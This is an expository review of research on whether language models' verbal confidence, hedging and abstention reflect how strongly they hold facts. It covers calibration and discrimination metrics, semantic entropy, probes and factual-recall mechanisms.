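# Whether a Language Model's Stated Uncertainty Tracks the Strength of Its Memory

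## The question, the rival answers and the measures

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a vast body of human writing. The weights store much of the factual content of that writing, some of it firmly and some of it barely. When a person asks a factual question without supplying a document or a search engine, the model answers from its weights. Many of these answers are right, but the wrong ones often read just as smoothly, so researchers want to know whether a model can signal that an answer is unreliable.

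The quiz collection TriviaQA includes a question about the name for a hare's nest. A model might reply "A form," "I think it's called a form, but I'm not sure," or "I don't know." The question here is what inside the model leads it to give one of these replies rather than another.

The natural guess is that a model's stated uncertainty reflects the strength of its memory, meaning how reliably it can produce the fact from its weights without looking it up. The model would then answer flatly when its memory is strong, hedge when it is weak, and refuse when it has almost none. But models also learn expressions of doubt from examples. A model could have learned where "I'm not sure" usually appears, just as it learned where "Yours sincerely" goes in a letter, and use the phrase there however well it remembers the fact.

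Expressed uncertainty is anything in a model's output that signals doubt, including hedging words, a low score or a refusal for lack of knowledge. Researchers call such a refusal abstention, and they call a score that the model states on request its verbal confidence. They can also measure confidence without asking the model for it. A model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next, so anyone with access to those numbers can look up the token probability of the answer it gave. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between explicit confidence, which a model puts into words, and implicit confidence, which the researcher computes from token probabilities.

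### Three explanations

When the model produces the answer "form", the internal activity that carries the recalled fact is called the retrieval signal, and it can be strong or weak. The simplest explanation of the hedge is a direct readout, meaning that the model's expressed uncertainty directly reflects the strength of this signal. If so, weakening the signal from outside would make the model hedge, and strengthening it would make the hedge disappear. Two questions with equally strong signals should also get equally confident replies, even if one is about hares and the other is about heart surgery.

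A more deflationary explanation is that hedging is only a learned style. Training teaches the model to sound careful about some subjects and phrasings and sure about the rest, regardless of the state of its memory. Steyvers and Peters give some reason to take this seriously. They suggest that models rarely express doubt because developers tune them towards answers that people prefer, and people tend to rate answers lower when they contain uncertainty. If style fully explains hedging, a reader could predict the hedge from the text of the question alone, and further training could double the rate of hedging without changing any stored fact. Among questions on the same subject with the same phrasing, hedging would be unrelated to memory strength.

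The remaining explanation is that the model forms an internal estimate of how good its answer is and learns in training how to put that estimate into words. The estimate draws on the retrieval signal and on other cues, perhaps the familiarity of a name or how well the answer fits the question. Stated uncertainty should then track memory strength only in part, and the remaining variation should not be purely noise. It should also be possible to change the estimate, and with it the stated confidence, without changing the answer. Errors can arise in the estimate itself or in how the model puts it into words.

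These explanations are hard to tell apart because models remember less about obscure subjects than about famous ones. A model that merely had a habit of hedging about obscure subjects would therefore hedge most where its memory is weakest, and on a quiz that mixed obscure and famous subjects, its hedging would look the same as a direct readout of memory strength. The useful tests hold the subject fixed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the option to decline, and modelled the choice to decline as a function of each model's confidence, the difficulty of the question and ten numbers that summarise the question's wording and subject. A habit of declining certain topics should have appeared as an effect of the ten numbers, but confidence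 had roughly ten times the effect of the alternatives. This counts against manner as the full explanation, at least for abstention. But ten numbers summarise a question only coarsely, and might not capture a habit that depends on a finer detail, such as a rare surname.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists have long had a version of this dispute about people, and Fleming and Daw (2017) state it precisely in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. Suppose someone watches a display and must say whether it moves left or right. The display produces noisy internal evidence, X_act, and the person answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, given the answer and the internal evidence, X_conf, available for judging it.

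In a first-order model, the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence (X_conf = X_act). Confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the boundary between the answers. In a two-way choice, it therefore never falls below 50%. A person who fits this model can never think that the answer just given is probably wrong, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have produced that answer.

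In a second-order model, X_conf is a separate sample that overlaps only partly with X_act, and the person uses it, together with the answer given, to work out what the deciding part of the mind had to go on. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same computation as judging somebody else's answer. Confidence can now fall below 50%, which amounts to noticing a mistake. Everything depends on the correlation between the two samples. If it is perfect and both are equally noisy, the second-order model collapses into the first-order one. (Fleming and Daw also describe a halfway case, the postdecisional model, in which more evidence arrives after the choice and joins the old. It too allows people to catch their errors.)

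A second-order judge should also gain from answering, since the answer is a clue to the evidence behind it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments with people that fit this prediction. Participants made better use of the available evidence in their confidence ratings when they could draw on information about their own response.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models. A first-order model would take its verbal confidence from the token probabilities used to select the answer. A second-order model would separately evaluate how well the answer fits the question. The direct readout is therefore a first-order theory, and the self-assessment is a second-order theory with a learned mapping at the end. The learned manner fits neither category, because both kinds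 of theory assume that a confidence report is about the answer.

Token probability is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for the retrieval signal. A model may be quite sure of a fact but undecided between "A form" and "It is called a form", which lowers its token probabilities. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, accordingly treats token probability as a measure of fluency, which reflects the quality of the answer along with much else. If an experiment shows that verbal confidence contains more information than token probability, a defender of the direct readout can fairly object that it may still contain no more than the retrieval signal.

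There is decent evidence that a model's answer scores carry something like first-order evidence from memory. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two cities has the larger population, using 50,000 pairs. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, chose correctly only 61.8% of the time. They measured how strongly it favoured its choice by the difference between the raw scores (logits) of the two options. As the true difference in population grew, this margin rose on correct answers and fell on wrong ones. A first-order signal should behave this way, because when the evidence is strong and the answer is still wrong, noise has usually tipped the choice by only a small margin. However, Fleming and Daw had already shown by simulation that all of their models, including the second-order ones, produce the same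 pattern. The city experiment is therefore informative about the answer scores but doesn't settle whether the model also evaluates them further, as Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues accept.

### The threshold

Unlike a rating, a refusal requires the model to turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no decision. Signal detection theory, which was developed in the study of human perception, separates two quantities that affect such decisions. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence lies in the two situations an observer must distinguish, here a right answer and a wrong one. The criterion, or confidence threshold, is the level of evidence above which the observer acts.

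Suppose a model holds five facts with strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it answers three questions and declines two. With the threshold at 0.8, it answers one and declines four. The model now says "I don't know" twice as often, although its memory is the same.

A model's threshold can move for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5 and two other models simple two-way classification tasks, and in some runs the prompt warned that one answer carried a high risk. All three models shifted their thresholds in line with the warning. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also model abstention as a confidence signal followed by a threshold, and they estimate that threshold.

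A count of refusals is therefore a poor measure of what a model remembers and a poor test of the three explanations. If developers train a model to refuse twice as often, they may have given it a new manner, or they may have moved a threshold on a signal that still follows memory. Which questions the model declines is better evidence. In the example above, the model declines questions about weakly held facts first at either setting. If its refusals were purely a manner, they would not follow the strength of its memory in this way.

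### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Two toy cases show how far apart the common measures can be. In both, a model answers ten questions and gets five right.

In the first case, the model rates each of its right answers at 99% and each of its wrong answers at 95%. It is far too confident, but anyone who knew this pattern could pick out every mistake by looking for the 95% ratings. In the second case, the model rates all ten answers at 50%. Half of them are right, so the ratings are accurate on average, but they don't help anyone decide which five to believe.

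Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

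With bins ten percentage points wide, all ten answers in the first case fall in the 90–100% bin. Their average confidence is 97% and their accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.47, which is very poor. In the second case, the ECE is zero.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its general level. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher rating than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first case contains 25 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher rating in all of them, so the AUROC is 1, the maximum. In the second case every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance.

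The flaw in the first case is also much easier to fix. Relabelling 99 as 100 and 95 as 0 makes the ratings perfect on both measures. Relabelling can't fix the second case, because the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it.

For this reason, overconfidence alone does not show that a model's statements fail to track its memory, since the model may only be setting its numbers too high. In Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was overconfident on multiple-choice questions but still had a respectable AUROC of 0.778. However, an overconfident model can convey differences in memory strength only if it uses the scale finely, for example by rating one answer 95 and another 99. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*,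 found that Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of exactly 100 more than 98% of the time on one set of hard questions, so its ratings conveyed almost none of whatever distinctions existed inside the model.

Servajean and Servajean stress that AUROC depends on how good the model is at the task, because the evidence behind the answer limits what a rating can draw on. A difference in AUROC between two models may therefore come from a difference in knowledge. To correct for this, they divide meta-d′, the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed ratings, by the sensitivity the model showed in the task. This ratio works for two-way choices, but Cacioli argues that it doesn't work for open questions such as the one about the hare, where there is no two-way choice to measure, and uses an information measure instead.

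Cacioli's automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the correct name appeared in a longer sentence. After the scoring was corrected, the model whose token probabilities had seemed the most informative of four dropped to third. Differences between models in this literature are therefore somewhat suspect when the models' answers also differ in length.

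A more basic problem is that calibration and discrimination compare a model's confidence with the truth rather than with the strength of its memory. A model can have a very strong memory of a popular misconception. If it states the misconception with full confidence, that confidence matches the strength of its memory even though the answer is false.

Faithfulness comes closer. It is the agreement between expressed uncertainty and internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score each assertion in a reply for decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give it on the strength of the wording alone. They estimate internal confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original. Then:

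faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model answers "A form", and when asked 20 more times it gives the same answer 12 times and says "a burrow" 8 times. Its internal confidence is 0.6. The unhedged answer has a decisiveness of 1 and so a faithfulness of 0.6, while a hedge that a reader would take to mean "60% likely" has a faithfulness of 1. A model that flatly says "a burrow" all 20 times also scores 1, which is appropriate here because faithfulness measures whether the stated confidence matches the internal confidence, not whether the answer is correct. But repetition is only indirect evidence of memory strength. A model that knows nothing about a person might call her American every time because that is its default guess, so its answers would all agree even though it has no memory of her.

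Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only then asked whether they would commit to each answer or withdraw it. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Kumaran shows that this gap does not prove that verbal confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withdraws an answer whenever a noisy estimate of its correctness falls below a threshold, that estimate will predict the withdrawals better than the mistakes, because it causes the withdrawals and only correlates with the mistakes.

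Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings whatever they shared with token probability. If verbal confidence were a noisy copy of the evidence for the answer, the remainder should predict nothing. In the four models that answer without first reasoning in writing, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but was at chance for correctness (0.49). This suggests that part of the ratings reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer and has little to do with whether the answer is right. Self-assessment could produce this result, as could a trained tendency to both sound sure and act sure. A direct readout explains it less easily, though token probability is only a stand-in for the evidence, as noted earlier.

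### Looking inside a model

A model's output often fits more than one explanation, so much of the best evidence comes from experiments on its internal activity. A layer is one of the steps in which a model processes its input. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that appears often in this research, has 62 layers. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that the model keeps at each token, which each layer uses and adds to. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a familiar name. Many features behave like directions, so the more of the property there is, the further the numbers move along the same line.

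A linear probe is a simple statistical model that estimates a quantity from the residual stream. For example, a researcher might record the stream after thousands of answers and fit a weighted sum that predicts which answers are right. If the probe also works on new answers, the stream contains information about correctness, but the model may not use it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read confidence even at positions where interference had no effect on the stated rating.

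To show that a model uses the information in its internal activity, researchers have to change that activity. In activation steering, they add a chosen direction to the residual stream and observe the output. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues averaged the activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added the resulting direction v at varying strength α, so that the stream r became r + αv. If adding a supposed confidence direction changes how often the model declines to answer, then that direction, or something linked to it, affects the decision.

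Patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. In one common design, the researcher first spoils the input, for instance by blanking out the answer the model is about to rate, and then restores the original activity at a single place to see whether the rating recovers. Ablation removes the activity at one place, often by replacing it with an average over many questions, to see what stops working. A partial effect from either method is ambiguous, since the model may carry the same information along several routes.

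## How strongly a model holds a fact

A model can fail to recall a fact for several reasons. The fact may never have been stored in its weights. It may be stored, but the model may not retrieve it for a particular question, or may retrieve it and still give a more familiar answer. Each of these is a weak memory in some sense, and a measure that detects one can miss the others.

### From the question to the answer

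The models in this literature are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds two contributions to the residual stream at every token:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of many units called heads, each of which can copy information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one token at a time and behaves somewhat like a lookup table, taking in a pattern and returning the content associated with it.

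In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how these parts combine to recall a fact. They studied two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

Recall begins at the last token of the subject, here "Music", where the early layers gather the subject's attributes. To see what they gather, Geva and colleagues translated the state at that token into the 50 vocabulary words it most strongly favoured, and counted how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half the words appeared in those passages. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut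 it by less than 30%. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the model gathers these attributes at "Music" without using "is owned by", the words that specify which attribute to recall.

Information from "is owned by" then travels to the last token of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer pointed most strongly to the word that the model went on to produce, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. The same word ranked only about 1,000th on average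 in the subject's own state, so this step does more than copy the top-ranked word from that state.

The output of these heads is the natural place to look for the retrieval signal. The signal could be weak because the early layers never gathered information about who owns Beats Music, or because the heads failed to extract it from everything else the model associates with the name. But Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their experiments don't show how a weak memory differs from a strong one.

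*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) attributes recall to several contributions that add up to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen models hold factual associations more in their attention modules. Even in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues had found attention heads whose own weights linked the subject to the answer, in 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer. A researcher who measures the retrieval signal at one place in one model may therefore catch only part of it, and the same measurement may work poorly in another model family.

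### Repetition in the training text

Repetition is the most intuitive source of a strong memory, and researchers can count it when the training text is public. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) searched for about 10,000 names in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train OLMo, an open family of models. It counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, appeared in the same stretch of text.

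They compared these counts with how simply the model represents each relation. For some relations, one matrix W and one offset b will carry the internal state s of almost any subject to the state o that produces the right answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

Researchers call this a linear representation. They can test it by using the map to edit a subject's state and checking whether the answer changes as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar as the instrument Miles Davis plays. The share of successful edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often, on average, the subject and answer in a relation's facts appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smallest model. When in training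 a relation reached that level made no difference. Larger models may need less repetition, though Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to tell.

Recall usually rose along with these representations, but one relation was an exception. Given five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Only 44% of the edits worked for this relation. So a model can recall facts it has rarely seen, and can do so by some means that the linear measure doesn't capture. The counts are also averages over whole relations, so they are little help in judging how firmly a model holds any one fact.

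If token probability and training frequency both measured memory strength, one should help predict the other. Merullo and colleagues tried to predict frequency from the log-probability of the right answer and the model's accuracy on the prompt, but did hardly better than guessing the average. When they added their linear measures, they could predict the answer word's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but still could not usefully predict how often the pair appeared together.

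A model might fail to recall a rare fact because the fact isn't in its weights, or because it is there but harder to retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these possibilities using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the crucial name or date, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if more than half the gradable answers were right on either task. To check recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The fact counted as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on all four questions.

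The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered straight away. Rarity mostly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages.

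The scoring exaggerates this contrast somewhat. A model counts as having stored a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions. If its successes on the four questions were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% per question would become 85% and 63% overall, which is close to the gap that Calderon and colleagues report. They are surely not independent, so this is an upper limit on the effect. Page views are also only a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. Still, even among facts that passed the storage test, rare ones were harder to recall, which is difficult to explain if the model simply never learned the rare facts.

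### Token probability and what else moves it

Token probability is much easier to obtain than a count of the training data. It is also specific to the question, since it measures how readily the model produces this answer here. But the probability of a whole answer is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(answer | question) = P(first token) × P(second token given the first) × …

An answer of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.81. An answer of ten such tokens has a probability of 0.35, although each token is just as probable. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true. Averaging also doesn't stop phrasings of the same answer, such as "A form" and "It is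 called a form", from competing for probability.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on the text in its prompt. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked three open models the same questions with no supporting passage, with a correct one, and with one that another model had rewritten to contain a plausible falsehood. They sampled 15 answers per question in each condition. On questions that the models mostly got right without a passage but mostly got wrong with the false one, the uncertainty computed from their raw output scores generally stayed low. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B named Joe Biden as the American president when it had no context. After reading that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it repeated the invented name, and the top output score rose from about 31 to 45. Both runs used the same weights, so the score rose because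 the prompt supplied an answer, not because of any change in what the model had stored about Biden.

Even without such interference, a model may adjust its probabilities for reasons mostly unrelated to the fact it is recalling. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced some of this adjustment to particular neurons in the last layer. One group, the entropy neurons, writes large values into directions of the residual stream that barely affect any word's score directly. But these values make the stream larger, and the model divides the stream by its size just before computing the scores, so all the scores shrink together.

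Suppose two candidate answers have scores of 4 and 2, and the rest are negligible. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives the leading answer 88%. If an entropy neuron halves both scores, to 2 and 1, the leading answer falls to 73%, even though it still ranks first and the model's memory of both answers is unchanged.

Stolfo and colleagues repeated a passage within GPT-2 Small's prompt, which normally makes a model very sure of what comes next. When they fixed one entropy neuron at its average level from before the repeat, the spread of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. They also found token frequency neurons, which push predictions towards or away from how often each word appears in the language, so an answer's probability can change because it is a common word.

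Stolfo and colleagues worked with models of up to 7 billion parameters and with ordinary text rather than factual questions, so the size of the effect on recall in current models is unknown. The adjustment can be useful, since the same neuron slightly worsened GPT-2's correct predictions but made its confident mistakes less confident. That may make token probability a better guide to accuracy but a less direct measure of the memory behind the answer.

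### Agreement across repeated answers

Asking the same question many times avoids some of these difficulties. If a model gives the same answer every time, in whatever words, its memory is presumably firmer than if it gives ten different ones. Kuhn and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. They sample several answers and use a smaller language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then add up the probabilities within each group, c, and compute the entropy of the groups:

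SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the probability lies on one meaning, and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Ordinary entropy is 0.94 because the three count as different answers, while semantic entropy is 0.33 because the first two count as one answer with probability 0.9. The lower figure better reflects the model's low uncertainty. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was a better predictor of which answers were right than ordinary entropy or asking the model whether its answer was true.

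But answers can also agree because they are all the same default guess. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore claim only that the method detects confabulations, meaning arbitrary wrong answers, and not every false statement a model makes. A falsehood that the model learned well and repeats every time has low semantic entropy.

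Semantic entropy can also be high when a model's memory is strong. Suppose half of the training text gives 1820 as the year of someone's birth and half gives 1822. A model that had stored both claims firmly might alternate between them, which would produce high semantic entropy. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is spread in the outcomes themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part, computed under a single model. Estimating the epistemic part would require averaging over the many different models that the training data could have produced, which is very hard with billions of weights. A weak memory is closer to missing information, so semantic entropy can only suggest how weak the memory is.

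A researcher who knows the right answer can count how often the model gives it, instead of how often the model's answers agree with each other. Zhou and colleagues use this share of correct answers as a proxy for what a model has learned, and Calderon and colleagues base their tests on it. If memory strength means how reliably a model produces a fact, this measure comes closest to it of all the measures. It still applies only to a particular question in a particular context, as the false passages show, and it misses facts that the model holds but never states.

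### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Such facts seem to be fairly common. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for them with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They took three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and added the right answer by hand if it had not come up. They then defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

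K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The definition doesn't specify where the scores come from, so it can be used to compare scores from three sources. The first is token probability. The second is P(True), which the researchers measure by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading off the probability of the word "True". The third is a linear probe trained on other questions to predict whether a proposed answer is right.

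One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and Gemma 2 9B mostly answered "BMW". The three methods scored six candidate answers as follows:

| Candidate answer | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
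| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order (K) | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Across all the questions, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other methods. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 7–9% of questions, depending on how strictly one counts, the model never gave a right answer, but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

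Gekhman and colleagues took steps to check that the probe was not supplying the knowledge itself or merely recognising answers that sound plausible. They kept the test facts out of its training and compared answers to the same question, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which questions are hard. They also trained it to score the model's own top answer, where this was right, above a wrong answer sampled at random. If anything, this should have taught it to score likely answers above ones that the model never gives. It is harder to rule out that the probe responds to general plausibility. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

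The probe's scores are also much better for ranking answers than as absolute values. It gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, which, read as the probability of being right, would suggest that the model probably didn't know the answer. A probe can show that a model's internal state separates right answers from wrong ones without showing how strongly the model holds either.

Calderon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the model. Most of the models they tested were worse at reversed questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the researchers offered the right answer among three wrong ones, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could pick out answers that they had failed to produce.

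Extra computation could also help a model recall a stored fact. When models built for written reasoning were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. None of these questions needed a chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning mainly helps the model find the fact. They can't entirely rule out that the model sometimes works out the answer from related facts. Either way, whether a fact counts as known can depend on whether the model reasons first, even though its weights are the same.

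Memory strength has no single measure, and the choice of measure can change whether a model seems to express too much confidence or too little. Suppose Gemma had answered the bus question with "BMW, but I'm not sure." Measured by token probability, that answer seems underconfident, since the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. But the model produces the right answer, "Volvo," only about once in a hundred attempts, so by the share of right answers it seems overconfident. The probe suggests that the model holds the right answer and that the hedge conceals it. A claim that stated uncertainty tracks memory is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how memory is measured.

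## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Most behavioural studies compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, which avoids having to measure memory. They ask the model for an answer and a confidence rating, mark the answer, and check whether right answers got higher ratings. This is only indirect evidence about memory, but models are usually right about what they remember well, so ratings unrelated to accuracy would probably not track memory either.

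The early results were mixed. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models to estimate whether their own answers were true. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as among the first evidence that models can express calibrated confidence under a suitable prompt. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes two other studies. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in models tuned with human feedback, stated scores can be better calibrated than estimates of token probability from repeated sampling. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were overconfident, with most scores between 80 and 100. Yona and colleagues found that models' hedging words poorly matched the variation across repeated answers.

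### Ratings and right answers

Overconfidence persisted as models improved. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered 35% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 63%, and o1, an early model built to reason in writing before it answers, 73%. Their average stated confidence was 94%, 94% and 95%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 22, but only because accuracy rose.

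People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models' confidence ratings responded to difficulty even less than people's do.

More recent models differ a good deal from one another. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model had to return a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. Some questions concerned physical scenes, some exact arithmetic, and some the wording of well-known books. The rest were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The main measure was the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

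Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing would.

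The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on calibration and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, its score would have been worse, at 0.143, so its ratings did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But a model could also beat 0.143 just by giving high ratings on arithmetic and low ones on unknowable questions, so a habit of doubting certain kinds of question could account for part of the result.

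Results on the unknowable questions suggest a habit of this sort. The stronger models mostly rated their answers at 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, but they picked the right option far more often than that. Perhaps the right options were easier to guess than the question writer intended. Either way, the models chose answers using some information that was missing from their ratings.

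*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports calibration and discrimination separately. Its figures for stated confidence in three sets of tests are:

| Model | First set: AUROC / ECE | Second set: AUROC / ECE | Third set: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 / 0.025 | 0.696 / 0.059 | 0.670 / 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 / 0.076 | 0.659 / 0.222 | 0.748 / 0.159 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 / 0.087 | 0.666 / 0.256 | 0.712 / 0.316 |
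| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 / 0.117 | 0.639 / 0.314 | 0.617 / 0.391 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best calibrated model every time. But in the third set, Qwen's ratings were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though Qwen's calibration error was about four times as large as Claude's.

In the first set, stated confidence also separated correct from incorrect answers better than agreement across ten repeated answers did for three of the four models. Claude scored 0.851 with stated confidence and 0.749 with agreement. A rating can therefore contain information that is missing from repeated answers, perhaps because a model that keeps making the same default guess can still rate it low.

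Good calibration on one kind of task doesn't guarantee it on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13, but Gemini 3, the second-best model at the task, had an error of 0.27. Most models were least reliable where they were most confident. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of only 0.008 among its highest ratings. Proofs test reasoning much more than memory, so these figures are weak evidence about recall.

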